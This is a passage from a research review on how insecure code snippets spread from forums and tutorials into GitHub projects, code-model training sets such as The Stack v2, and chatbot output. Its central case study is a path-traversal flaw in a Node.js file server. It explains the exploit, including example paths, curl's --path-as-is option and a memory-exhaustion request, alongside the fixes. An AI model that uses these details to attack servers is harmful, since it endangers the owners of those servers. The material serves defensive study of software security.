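The figure of three million is probably too high, because the researchers treated every version of a file from before the fix as vulnerable, although some may be older than the flaw. The true share of fixes may be higher than 1.3%, because they counted a copy as fixed only if it matched a later version of the original file. Copies that maintainers had repaired in their own way went into a separate "unknown" category. The files also come from established projects rather than forums, but they are still useful evidence about what happens to copied code, and there's no obvious reason why developers would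 look after forum snippets more carefully.

### Changing what developers copy

Warnings in the comments don't seem to stop people from copying insecure code. In the Android study, insecure snippets with security warnings matched more apps than those without, and the empty TrustManager had warnings too. The warnings probably didn't cause the copying, since popular posts attract more warnings and are copied more often.

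*Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!* (Fischer, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) tried to make warnings harder to ignore. It modified the site's pages with nudges, design changes that steer people toward a choice without removing the alternatives. A classifier checked snippets for insecure cryptography, and the page displayed a warning around any insecure snippet, with explanations attached to the lines responsible. The page also listed safer snippets for the same purpose below. If a user copied the insecure code anyway, the rest of the page blurred. Search results showed posts with only secure snippets first.

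The approach depends on having a safer snippet to recommend. For 99.4% of the insecure snippets, the researchers' system found a secure one on the forum that served the same purpose.

In a test of the nudges, 27 people, mostly students, had an hour to complete five Java tasks with only Stack Overflow for help. Sixteen saw the nudges and 11 saw the ordinary site. Nobody told them the study was about security. Overall, the group with nudges wrote significantly more secure code, and the nudges had no measurable effect on whether the code worked.

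Most of the improvement was in two tasks. For creating an encryption key, 84.6% of the solutions in the group with nudges were secure, compared with 40% in the other group. For writing a TrustManager, the figures were 76.9% and 33.3%. Each of these percentages is based on at most 16 solutions. Both groups did well at choosing an encryption method. The group with nudges did somewhat better at setting up an encrypted connection and at creating the random starting value that some encryption methods need, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

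In the group with nudges, all the insecure solutions to the connection task came from snippets that the page had clearly marked as insecure. In the starting-value task, four insecure solutions came from snippets that the classifier had wrongly marked as safe. Other participants combined pieces of two safe snippets into something insecure, which labels on individual snippets would not prevent.

Fischer and colleagues suspect that the blurring caused much of the nudges' effect. Participants in both groups copied insecure code to the clipboard at similar rates, but those who saw the nudges tended to discard it before pasting. They clicked on the recommendations only 22 times. Since everyone in that group saw all the nudges, the experiment can't show how well any of them would work alone. It also can't show whether professionals would keep paying attention after months of warnings.

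Verdi and colleagues built a browser extension on similar lines. It checks each post against a database of vulnerable C++ snippets, warns the reader and suggests alternatives. Fourteen of the 15 developers who had replied to their vulnerability reports thought automatic checks would be useful, but the researchers didn't test whether the extension changed what anyone copied.

Warnings that depend on known flaws often come too late. Jallow and colleagues examined 29 cases in which a project had copied a vulnerable snippet and a commenter had pointed out the flaw. In 17 of them, the developer copied the code before the first such comment, on average 1,060 days before. In the other 12, the comment had been there for more than a year on average when the developer copied the code. A good warning might have helped those 12 developers. For the other 17, Jallow and colleagues propose a tool that monitors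 a post after someone has copied from it and reports any security comments or fixes. They knew of no tool that did this. Such a tool could start with projects that link to the post they copied from, as 13 of the 43 projects with missed fixes did.

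## One vulnerable file-server snippet followed from 2010 to chatbots

Most studies of copied code examine one stage of its spread from public posts to model output. Akhoundali and colleagues tried to follow a single example through every stage. They traced a short program with a serious flaw through fifteen years of tutorials and forum posts, counted the public projects that attackers could exploit through it, and then asked chatbots to write the same program.

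### How the file server leaks files

The program is a static file server, which sends files from a folder to anyone who requests them over the web. Developers often run one to preview a website on their own computers. This one is for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. Two lines decide which file to send:

```js
const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
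```

The first line takes the path from the visitor's request, and the second joins it to the folder the server is running in. If that folder is `/home/myapp` and the visitor requests `/logo.png`, the server sends `/home/myapp/logo.png`.

Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder". If a visitor requests `/../../etc/passwd`, the `join` function first builds `/home/myapp/../../etc/passwd` and then simplifies it to `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the computer's user accounts. The server sends that file because the program never checks that the result is still inside `/home/myapp`. This flaw, called path traversal (CWE-22), lets an attacker read any file the server program can read. On Linux, these include a file with the program's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys.

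Many versions of the program also load a whole file into memory before sending it. An attacker can request `/dev/urandom`, an endless source of random data, and the server will run out of memory and crash.

A few more lines repair the path traversal:

```js
const root = process.cwd() + path.sep;
const filename = path.join(root, uri);
if (!filename.startsWith(root)) {
  response.writeHead(404);
  return response.end();
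}
```

The server now refuses any request whose final path doesn't begin with the public folder. `path.sep` adds a slash (a backslash on Windows) to the end of the folder's name, as the software company OpenReplay recommends on its blog. Without the slash, a visitor could still read files in a neighbouring folder called `/home/myapp-private`, since that name also begins with `/home/myapp`.

The slash is easy to forget, and Mozilla's current tutorial, MDN Web Docs' *Node.js server without a framework*, leaves it out when checking the beginning of the path. Its server blocks the request for `/etc/passwd`, but because the public folder is named `static`, it would still serve files from a neighbouring folder whose name starts with `static`.

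### Fifteen years of copies and warnings

The oldest copy the researchers found is *Node.JS static file web server*, which the GitHub user ryanflorence posted in 2010 on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing snippets. It has 543 stars, which users give to things they like or want to find again, and 204 forks, both high numbers for a Gist.

A reader commented in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but a third tested the code and declared it safe. In June 2018, a commenter described the attack exactly and gave an example path that would reach a protected system file. A user replied in March 2020, guessing that the commenter was "not familiar with how path.join works" and insisting that the path couldn't leave the folder.

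The snippet also had an outdated function call, which readers handled much better than the path traversal flaw. The code calls `path.exists`, which Node.js later replaced with `fs.exists`, and at least eight commenters on ryanflorence's page mention the change. In June 2016, one user posted a full new version with the message "Fixed the whole code. Enjoy". It uses the newer function but still has the path traversal flaw. The old call was easier to notice because it produced an error for everyone who tried the program on a recent version of Node.js, while the path traversal flaw had no effect until somebody exploited it.

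The vulnerable code then appeared in more prominent places. Mozilla's documentation for web developers, which volunteers help write, included it from 2015 until 2022. It reached a Stack Overflow answer in late 2015, and although users edited that answer several times, it was still vulnerable when Akhoundali and colleagues wrote their paper. The paper gives a figure of 758,000 views, apparently for the page with that answer. In 2016, the code appeared under another Stack Overflow question, which has had over 88,000 views. A developer there suspected the flaw but couldn't confirm it, so readers continued to assume the code was safe. Several Node.js courses also taught the code.

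This history is well dated, but the dates don't prove that each author copied from the one before. Some copies do credit their sources. In another Gist, *Node.JS static file web server*, the user t-bltg put links to the 2010 Gist and a Stack Overflow answer above the code. The code has the newer `fs.exists` and the old flaw, and most of the rest is identical to the 2010 version. This is strong evidence of copying, though it doesn't show which of the two pages t-bltg pasted from. For the Mozilla and Stack Overflow versions, the researchers describe the code as migrating from place to place but report no such credits.

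The researchers also looked at when the vulnerable code entered the GitHub projects. The yearly numbers rose until 2017, soon after the Mozilla and Stack Overflow versions appeared, and rose again from 2019, when a popular free Node.js course came out. The researchers caution that the link to the course needs more evidence and that a growing number of developers would produce more vulnerable projects anyway.

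### Why testers thought the code was safe

Not everyone who dismissed the warnings was careless, because the obvious test for the flaw makes a vulnerable server look safe. Suppose a developer starts the server and types `http://localhost:8888/../../etc/passwd` into a browser. The browser removes the `../` segments before sending the address, so the server receives a request for `/etc/passwd`. The server looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd`, finds nothing and returns an error. The developer wrongly concludes that the server blocked the attack.

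The same thing happens with curl, a command-line program that developers use to send web requests, unless the user adds the `--path-as-is` option. Attackers can easily add that option or write their own program. Akhoundali and colleagues believe this behavior is the main reason the misunderstanding lasted so long, and the 2014 comment from someone who had tested the code fits their explanation.

A working demonstration would have settled the argument at any point. Akhoundali eventually posted a single curl command with the extra option under the 2010 Gist as a demonstration, adding "I'm 15 years late to the party". The researchers also posted information under the two Stack Overflow questions. The Gist still has the original vulnerable code at the top.

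### Counting the exploitable projects

To find out how far the flaw had spread, the researchers built a pipeline that searched GitHub, discarded files that looked safe and attacked the rest. The table shows how many files were left after each stage.

| Stage | Files left |
|---|---|
| GitHub's code search finds the relevant function names | 41,870 |
| The static analyser Semgrep flags a possible flaw | 8,397 |
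| The program starts and accepts connections | 4,489 |
| The attack retrieves a file from outside the folder | 1,756 |

GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for a query. The researchers got around this limit by running many narrower searches, adding words that appeared in some of the files they had already found. Together, these overlapping searches returned far more than 1,000 files.

For the attack, the researchers ran each program in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own file system. They placed a file of random text at the top level of that file system, outside the folder the server was supposed to publish, and sent a series of requests for it. If a program returned the text, it was exploitable. A plain sequence of dots and slashes was enough in 1,749 cases. In the other seven, the researchers had to encode the dots or start from an existing subfolder.

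This count is unusually reliable because the researchers broke into every program they counted. Earlier studies' counts of flawed C++ answers and insecure Android snippets depend on an analyser or a classifier being right. Semgrep alone would have given a much less certain answer here, since the attack failed on 2,733 of the 4,489 flagged files that ran.

The paper usually describes the result as 1,756 projects, but that number is a count of vulnerable files. Since 36 repositories had two such files each, the number of projects is probably about 1,720. More importantly, the pipeline looked for any exploitable file server built from the same standard Node.js functions, rather than for copies of the 2010 code, so some of these developers may have written the faulty lines themselves.

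The figure is certainly too low as a measure of how common the flaw is. The pipeline couldn't start 3,908 of the flagged programs. When the researchers started the 30 most popular of these by hand, nine were vulnerable. The same rate across the whole group would add almost 1,200 files, though popular projects may not be typical. The researchers also left out forks, and the most popular project in their dataset had over 5,200.

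The paper's claim about severity is less convincing. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and report a median of 9.1, which counts as critical. Under their scoring rules, a program gets 9.1 only if an attacker can both read its files and crash it, and the researchers crashed only 484 of the 1,756 programs. A program that leaks files over a network but can't be crashed scores 7.5, which is high rather than critical, so the median should have been 7.5 at most.

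A successful attack in a container also doesn't show that outsiders can reach the real program. Some maintainers said they used the server only for development or testing. The researchers correctly answer that anyone on the same network could still attack it while it is running, but the danger is much smaller than on a public website.

### Writing and sending the repairs

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a patch for each vulnerable file. When they simply asked chatbots to fix the path traversal, the chatbots changed unrelated code and sometimes introduced new flaws, such as an error page that printed the requested path in a way that let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser.

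The researchers therefore designed the fix themselves and told GPT-4 to add a check that refuses any request containing two dots in a row. This is cruder than comparing the final path with the public folder, and it would block a harmless file with two consecutive dots in its name. But it works on every operating system and doesn't require working out which folder the developer meant to publish. A typical patch added five lines. GPT-4 most often took two attempts, with up to 20 allowed. Automatic checks confirmed that the program still ran and the attack no longer worked for 1,600 patches.

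Leiden University's news item about the research, *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025), wrongly reports that around 1,600 of the projects "have already been patched". The 1,600 patches worked on the researchers' own server, but only 63 projects had fixed their public code by the time of the paper.

Getting maintainers to accept a repair was the hardest part. A public report about a popular project could tip off attackers, so the researchers contacted 31 very popular projects privately. Thirteen of them (42%) fixed the flaw. For less popular projects, the researchers first opened a public issue with no details, asking for a private way to communicate. If the flaw was still there after 30 days, they sent a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainer can accept or reject. Of the 433 pull requests, maintainers accepted 46 and wrote their own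 fix in four more cases, a rate of just over 11%. Across both groups, 63 of 464 reports (14%) led to a fix.

The two groups of projects were too different for the gap between 42% and 11% to show that private contact works better. A very popular project is more likely to have an active maintainer and users who would be angry about a break-in.

Maintainers closed 24 of the pull requests without accepting them, and some explained why. Two said the code was only for development, and one said it was only for testing. Two thought the message was spam. Four preferred their own fix. One of these four maintained material for a web development course at a top American university and fixed a newer version of the course.

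The researchers didn't send a full report about most of the vulnerable files. They eventually limited their public reports to projects with more than five stars and a change within the past year, because many of the others were abandoned. This was sensible, but it meant that more than 96% of the vulnerable projects they had found were still unfixed and available as training data when they published.

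### Asking chatbots for the same program

The researchers then tested several popular chatbots in two ways. In the first, they asked for a static file server without third-party libraries, then asked the chatbot to make it secure. In the second, they asked for a secure file server from the start. They repeated each procedure ten times per chatbot and attacked the resulting programs.

| Request | Vulnerable programs, out of 80 |
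|---|---|
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 (95%) |
| A follow-up request to make that server secure | 42 (52.5%) |
| A secure file server, requested at the start | 56 (70%) |

The 80 programs came from eight chatbots, ten from each, counting different modes of one product separately. The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and the balanced, creative and precise modes of Microsoft's Copilot. GPT-3.5 and the balanced mode never produced a secure server, so they account for 20 of the vulnerable programs in every row. Among the other six chatbots, 22 of 60 programs were vulnerable after the follow-up request for security, compared with 36 of 60 when the request came at the start. Copilot's precise mode did best after the follow-up. Its creative mode was the only chatbot that did better with the request at the start than with the follow-up.

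It isn't clear why the follow-up worked better. A chatbot may spot the missing check more easily when reviewing a finished program than when writing one from scratch, but the researchers didn't test this. The difference may also be partly due to which chatbots they happened to choose. Ten answers from one chatbot to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the 80 programs provide much less information than 80 independent tests would.

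Asking for no third-party libraries also made the task riskier than everyday programming. Many ready-made file servers for Node.js already include the necessary check, and the prompt ruled them out. The restriction makes sense for studying this particular pattern, but the 95% shouldn't be read as a rate for file servers in general. (Using a package is no guarantee either. GitLab's *CVE-2022-25848* (2022) records a similar path-joining flaw in every version of a package called static-dev-server.)

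These results come from old chatbots. The paper doesn't date the test, but GPT-3.5 came out in 2022, and Microsoft offered the three Copilot modes in 2023 and 2024. Researchers have studied the same type of flaw in newer models, but with different tasks. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), path traversal was the most common flaw in generated Go programs, at 33.2%. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) also found path traversal, mostly in programs that didn't clean the visitor's input well enough. An attacker could get around some checks by putting the expected characters elsewhere in the file name.

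One of the Go examples resembles the Node.js flaw. A program written by DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B joins the name of an uploaded file to the path of an uploads folder without checking the result. But since version 1.17, released in 2021, Go has removed any folder names from an uploaded file's name before passing it to the program, so the obvious attack would fail on a current installation. Counting suspicious joins can therefore overstate the danger, which is a good reason to test programs by attacking them, as Akhoundali and colleagues did.

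*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) uses real attacks on web applications with several kinds of flaw. When the researchers called the model directly with no reminder about security, attacks succeeded against 9 of the 23 programs that completed all the security tests. With detailed instructions written to match those tests, attacks succeeded against 4 of 21. Although these numbers are small, they suggest that asking for security still helps but doesn't always work. They don't show whether the 95% for the file server has fallen. Repeating the original test on a current model would be easy, since the attack is a single curl command.

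### Where the chatbots got the flaw

The test shows that the chatbots wrote exploitable servers, but it provides much weaker evidence of why. Akhoundali and colleagues write in one place that the chatbots "have learned the vulnerable code pattern" and, more cautiously in another, that the many copies "seem to have poisoned" popular models. The cautious version is better because the researchers had no access to the training data and no comparison model trained without the snippet. They found only that the chatbots' programs resemble a pattern that was common online.

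As with the joined SQL query, that resemblance has another plausible explanation. Joining the two paths without a check is the shortest way to write a working file server, so a model that had learned only from the Node.js manual might do the same. Either explanation would account for a high rate of vulnerable programs, so even a rate of 95% isn't enough to distinguish them.

Details of the code could indicate whether a chatbot's program came from the 2010 snippet. The 2010 version has several quirks, including a missing comma that accidentally makes one variable global and a start-up message that ends with "CTRL + C to shutdown". t-bltg's copy has both. Someone writing a file server independently would be unlikely to reproduce them together, so finding them in a chatbot's output would be good evidence that the code came from that snippet. The researchers report only whether each program was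 exploitable, not how closely it matched the known copies.

Retrieval could also explain some of the outputs. Microsoft's Copilot could search the web while answering, and its three modes produced 30 of the 80 programs in each condition. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers prevented or checked for such searches. If Copilot found and adapted code from one of the popular tutorials, the flaw came from a human source without passing through the training data.

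Code in the conversation can't explain the flaws in the first answers, because the researchers describe the program they want in words. It might explain some of the failures after the follow-up, when the chatbot's own vulnerable program was already in the conversation. *SoK* (2025) tested whether models copy a flaw from an example in the prompt by comparing models that saw vulnerable code with models that saw a patched version. Across six models, the effect was between 1.0% and 5.5%, which could easily be due to chance. That is some evidence against this explanation, though it comes from different models and tasks.

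The chatbots wrote only four safe servers at first, but 38 after a simple request to make the code secure. Missing knowledge therefore can't fully explain the flaw, since at least some of the chatbots could write a working check but left it out by default. That behavior would be equally consistent with having learned from many vulnerable examples and with giving the simplest answer to the question.

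Even if training data is the cause, the researchers can't say whether the GitHub projects or the tutorials and forum posts mattered more. The answer would affect the remedy, because correcting a few widely read pages is quick, but correcting well over a thousand repositories has proved very slow. Either way, the copies in existing datasets would remain. Finding out would require searching a model's training corpus for the snippet or, better, training a model without it.

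## What the training datasets contain

Researchers can search a training corpus for a flawed file server only if the model's developers have published the corpus. The best-documented corpus for code is The Stack v2, which *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face, built it to train three code models called StarCoder2. The largest model's training set has about 913 billion tokens, 85% of which are source code from public repositories.

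### From public repositories to a training set

BigCode started with the September 2023 copy of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public code. From each GitHub repository, it took only the latest archived version of the main branch. This left out code that developers had replaced in the same repository. But the latest version of an abandoned project can be ten years old, and BigCode set no age limit.

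BigCode then checked the repositories' licences. A public record of GitHub activity listed a licence for only about 3% of the repositories, so BigCode ran a licence-detection program on the rest. It kept files with no licence and files with a permissive licence, which allows almost any reuse. It dropped commercial code and code under copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms.

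BigCode then applied quality filters, which mostly remove files that nobody wrote by hand, such as tables of data. The vulnerable SQL query at the start of this report would pass them all because it has short lines and plenty of letters.

| Step | What BigCode removed | Does it test for security or age? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | All but the latest archived version of each repository | Leaves out some old code, with no age limit |
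| Licence check | Copyleft and commercial code | No |
| Quality filters | Data files, automatically generated files, files with very long lines | No |
| Near-duplicate removal | All but one file from each group of similar files | Uses the date only to break ties |
| Redaction | Names, email addresses, passwords and keys | Hides leaked passwords but keeps the surrounding code |
| Malware scan | 59,442 files | Finds malicious programs, not programming mistakes |
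| Opt-outs | 22,066 files, at their owners' request | No |

The malware scan is the step closest to a security test. BigCode scanned 654 million files with the antivirus program ClamAV and removed 0.009% of them. ClamAV isn't designed to flag a file server with a path traversal flaw, because that isn't malware. None of the steps uses a static analyser or compares the code with a list of deprecated functions.

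Size alone doesn't rule out such checks. *SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli et al., 2026) analysed the structure of 52.1 million files from Stack-Edu, an educational subset of The Stack v2, in 7.1 hours on one large server. It also turned 32 Semgrep rules into searches of the resulting index, which narrowed the code to inspect to a median of 0.3% of the total. However, the converted rules can't follow a visitor's input through a program, so they can't tell whether a query built by joining strings is dangerous. They would produce a shortlist for a proper analyser to check.

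### Which copy survives

Removing near-duplicates can determine whether a corpus contains a flawed file or its repaired version. BigCode's program splits each file into overlapping runs of five tokens. It estimates the similarity of two files by dividing the number of distinct runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. BigCode groups files that score at least 0.7 and keeps one file per group, preferring the copy from the repository with more stars and forks.

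Suppose a vulnerable file has 200 tokens, and somebody repairs a copy by inserting 30 more in one place. If no five-token run occurs twice within a file, the original has 196 runs, the repaired copy has 226, and they share 192. There are 230 different runs across the two files, so their similarity is 192/230, or about 0.83. The deduplication program therefore treats them as duplicates and keeps the copy from the more popular repository, even if that copy is the vulnerable one. Lozhkov and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

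Removing near-duplicate files also limits how far copying can multiply a flaw in the training data, but a snippet pasted into a hundred otherwise different files can survive in all of them. Pennino and colleagues measured this kind of repetition by comparing the structure of functions and classes while ignoring names and values. Excluding the shortest, 33.8% of functions and classes in Java and 4.4% of those in C had a structure that occurred more than 100 times. Most of this was routine code, such as functions that return a stored value, so the figures don't show how many forum snippets survived.

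### Forum posts and documentation

BigCode also added Stack Overflow directly, from a September 2023 copy of its archive. This part has 11.4 million questions with their answers and 10.26 billion tokens, or 1.1% of the largest model's training set. Lozhkov and colleagues write that they left out questions with fewer than three answers, but the actual rule was probably looser. At three answers each, 11.4 million questions would need at least 34 million answers, which is nearly all of the roughly 36 million that PPC Land (2026) reports for the site's 24 million questions.

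BigCode checked the quality of the forum text mainly by testing for relevance. It used Llama 2 to rate 20,000 pairs of questions and answers, then trained a filter on the ratings to remove mismatched pairs. An insecure answer would still score well if it addressed the question exactly. BigCode didn't apply the malware scan or near-duplicate removal to the forum posts.

The training text includes each answer's vote count and marks answers that the asker accepted. These labels are weak evidence that code is secure, since voters often miss security flaws. The format omits dates, so an answer that uses the old pandas `append` isn't identified as outdated unless its author mentions a version. It also omits the comments under an answer, where readers often post warnings. The Stack Overflow answer with the vulnerable file server was online and uncorrected in September 2023, so the training text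 probably includes it without any warnings that readers left in the comments.

Documentation makes up another 1.6 billion tokens, less than a sixth of the amount from the forum. BigCode collected it from the websites of popular libraries, free programming books and selected reference sites, including Mozilla's. Mozilla had removed the vulnerable file server in 2022, so if BigCode visited the site in 2023, it would not have collected that code there. But BigCode also took programming pages from existing web collections, which could still contain the old tutorial.

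### What closed laboratories disclose

Outsiders can't do this kind of checking for most widely used models. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in early 2024 that OpenAI and Google disclosed no development details for GPT-4 and Gemini. Other companies, including the developers of Code Llama and DeepSeekCoder, had released their models for anyone to run but kept the training data private. A few projects, including OLMo from the research institute Allen AI, had published both the model and its training data.

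Earlier models give some idea of what the private datasets contain. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the last openly documented models before the leading developers stopped publishing their data, such as Meta's LLaMA, used Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Licensing agreements like OpenAI's with Stack Overflow show that a company has access to the archive, but not which posts it kept or whether it checked them for flaws. Outsiders can't tell whether a closed laboratory filters its code much more carefully than BigCode did, or less carefully.

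### Files that somebody later fixed

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for flawed files in The Stack v2 without analysing the code. They used World of Code, a collection of nearly all public code that researchers had already used to find orphan vulnerabilities. They took the hash of each file version in the dataset and searched for commits in any public repository that had changed that version. They counted the old version as buggy if the commit message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", and as vulnerable if it contained a CVE number.

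The search covers all repositories, so it can find a fix in one project even when the dataset's copy comes from another project that never applied it. This helps explain why the dataset contains so many superseded files even though BigCode took only the latest version of each repository.

| | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| File versions | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Share with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
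| Of the files with newer versions, share changed by a bug-fix commit | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Of the files changed by bug-fix commits, share tied to a CVE | 2.36% | 1.88% |
| Share of all file versions that are a first version nobody changed | 58.4% | 52.8% |

The 2.36% is a share of the files with bug fixes, which are themselves a share of the files with newer versions. Multiplying the three percentages suggests that about 0.07% of the larger set has a later fix for a known CVE.

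Even that is a rough estimate, because the bug-fix and CVE percentages come from a sample of one in 128 commits, not files. Many commits can change a file version that exists in many projects, so it has more chances to enter the sample. Jahanshahi and Mockus write that multiplying the sample's counts by 128 gives totals for the whole dataset, but this produces 649 million file versions that have a newer version, which is more than the larger set contains.

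The researchers also searched all of the smaller set for CVE fixes, which provides a check on the sample. Scaling up the sample predicts about 97,000 affected file versions, but the full search found 19,944, or about one file in 4,400. Commits that mentioned 6,947 different CVEs had changed these files. The full count is the most reliable security figure in the study.

Searching for fixes that mention a CVE number gives little indication of how much vulnerable code the dataset contains overall. Most flaws in small projects never get a CVE number, and a maintainer who fixes one may not mention it. The method also can't find a flaw that nobody has fixed, and DICOS has the same limitation on the forum. More than half of the files in each set are first versions that nobody ever changed, so the method can't flag them. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest that these files may be little used and of low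 quality, but they acknowledge that this is an inference. A file may also have stayed unchanged because it was a short program that worked the first time.

Other errors push the count up. Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that every file changed by a security fix was vulnerable, although the same fix might also update a test or a changelog. For bug fixes in general, they checked 20 randomly chosen commits and found three that weren't clearly fixes, but the sample is too small to give a precise error rate.

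The smaller set's better results in the table are not good evidence that cleaning worked. Jahanshahi and Mockus treat this set as the more thoroughly cleaned version, but according to Lozhkov and colleagues, it differs mainly in covering 17 programming languages instead of 619. Jahanshahi and Mockus also expected the larger set to contain the smaller one, but found an overlap of only 26%.

The median date of the commits that updated these files was June 2020, more than three years before the archive copy that BigCode used, so many of the repairs were already available. Jahanshahi and Mockus therefore propose replacing old versions automatically. This seems worthwhile, particularly for the files with CVE fixes, though a newer version can introduce new bugs. Jahanshahi and Mockus didn't train a model or examine any model's output, so their study doesn't show that a model learned from the flawed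 files in the dataset.

### Why the recorded source is unreliable

The Stack v2 lists a repository for each file. Jahanshahi and Mockus compared it with the earliest repository containing the same file in World of Code. In the larger set, 15.5% of file versions existed in more than one project. For 67.4% of these reused files, or about 61 million, the listed repository wasn't the earliest one. In the smaller set, the figure was 61.8%.

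Jahanshahi and Mockus call these origins misidentified. Some of the mismatches are probably a side effect of removing duplicates, since BigCode keeps the copy from the more popular repository, whoever wrote it first. The earliest repository isn't always the true source. If a developer copied a file from a forum answer, the search would identify the developer's project as the origin. The search also misses altered copies.

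The researchers were mainly concerned about licences. Of the files with mismatched origins, 36.9% had a different licence status in the earliest repository, and about 2.9 million came from projects with restrictive licences. The first version of The Stack had a related weakness. *MixtureVitae* (2025) explains that BigCode judged the licence of each repository as a whole, which can miss outside libraries included under other terms.

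Copying also undermines any plan to remove insecure code by its source. If a company deleted the files listed under the name of a repository with a poor security record, copies listed under other names would remain. Searching by hash would find the exact copies, and a similarity search would find some of the altered ones, but neither would reliably find a few lines pasted into a larger file. Excluding Stack Overflow would remove 1.1% of the largest model's training tokens but leave every snippet that developers had already pasted into their projects. To remove those snippets, the company would have to check the code itself.

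### What is entering newer datasets

The Stack v2 contains public code as it was in 2023. The number of new Stack Overflow questions has kept falling since then, to 108,981 in 2025, according to PPC Land. A company that downloads the Stack Overflow archive today therefore gets nearly the same collection that BigCode used.

The remaining questions are also harder. Han and colleagues used a language model to sort a sample of Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. With fewer basic questions, such as how to add a row to a table, people have fewer occasions to post the current method.

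There may also be fewer people to correct those answers. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors found that users with high reputation scores withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). AI may not be the only reason. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that on a sister site for programmers using the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, the share of accepted answers written by users with the highest reputations fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. ChatGPT was released too late in 2022 to explain the drop.

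Public discussion hasn't declined everywhere. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in posts requesting information on Reddit. But the finding is about these requests, so it doesn't show that Reddit is replacing Stack Overflow as a source of code examples.

Some newer datasets take more from each repository, including old versions of files. These versions still contain any vulnerabilities that the project has since fixed. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) found that the full history of a typical repository contains the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. Chopra ran BigCode's publicly released script for removing near-duplicates on these histories. The script keeps whichever similar version it reads first, and in a random sample of repositories it kept the current version of only 52% of files. Putting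 the newest versions first raised this to 94% with almost no drawback. The Stack v2 avoided the problem by taking only one version of each repository. Chopra didn't test how the choice of which version to keep affects a trained model.

Language models now write some of the code in public repositories. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) ran an automatic detector on changes to the top 1,000 GitHub repositories from 2022 to 2025 and found that a substantial share of new code was AI-generated. AI-generated code was most common in tests, documentation and routine code that connects components, while people still wrote most of the core logic. The study also found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects and attributes them to developers using the same models. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is that the templates look alike, and it depends on the detector having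 correctly identified which code was AI-generated.

BigCode's filters would catch little of this code. They remove a file as automatically generated if it matches known patterns or has a phrase such as "this file is generated" in its first five lines. A function pasted from a chatbot usually has no such label. Removing near-duplicates might not help much either. In a sample of Python and JavaScript files, Pennino and colleagues found that 73% of heavily repeated functions and classes differed in their names or values, and most of those differed too much for the usual 0.7 threshold to catch them.

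Developers also add model-written code to training data on purpose. Such code is a kind of synthetic data, which is material that a program generates for training. *OctoLong* (2026) describes a training mix with about 1.9 million synthetic code samples from the corpus of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series. These samples make up 26% of the samples in a group of five sources of code and related text. Synthetic code could reduce the share of outdated examples if the model that writes it uses current libraries, but it could also repeat that model's insecure patterns many times, and testing whether the samples run wouldn't catch them.

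Nobody appears to have measured flawed model output returning to a training corpus and affecting the next model. *AI Code in the Wild* comes closest, but it follows the code only as far as repositories. A full test would have to identify the insecure model-written code in a corpus, then compare models trained with and without it. Identifying that code is difficult. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) examined published collections of vulnerable code and found none that labelled individual samples as human-written or AI-generated in a form that users could act on. A researcher who finds an insecure template in a new corpus therefore often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

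## How models learn a pattern, and how far an output can be traced back

Training on a single flawed file changes a model's parameters very slightly. The code it later writes depends on the combined effect of an enormous number of such changes, so it is hard to say which copy of a snippet, if any, is responsible for a particular output.

### Learning from frequency

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a piece of text from the corpus. The training program then computes the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. This procedure does not check whether code in the corpus is safe or current.

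Suppose that 1,000 Python files are identical up to the point where a function builds a database query. In 900 of them, the next token begins the insecure version, which joins the visitor's input to the command. In the other 100, it begins the safe version. If the model gives the insecure token a probability of q and the safe one the rest, the total loss is:

```
loss(q) = −900 ln(q) − 100 ln(1 − q)
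```

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where 900/q = 100/(1 − q), so q = 0.9. The average loss per file is then 0.325. It would be 0.693 if the model gave both versions equal odds, and 0.470 if it gave the insecure version a probability of 0.99. The best-fitting model therefore reproduces the proportions in the data. Real training is messier, because contexts are rarely identical and the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

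The share of insecure outputs can still differ from 90%, because it also depends on how the software picks each token. If it always takes the most likely one (greedy decoding), every output will be insecure. Many systems instead adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, then pick a token at random according to the adjusted probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the insecure version's probability rises to 98.8%, and at 2 it falls to 75%. So finding a flaw in 95% of a chatbot's programs doesn't show that 95% of the training examples had it.

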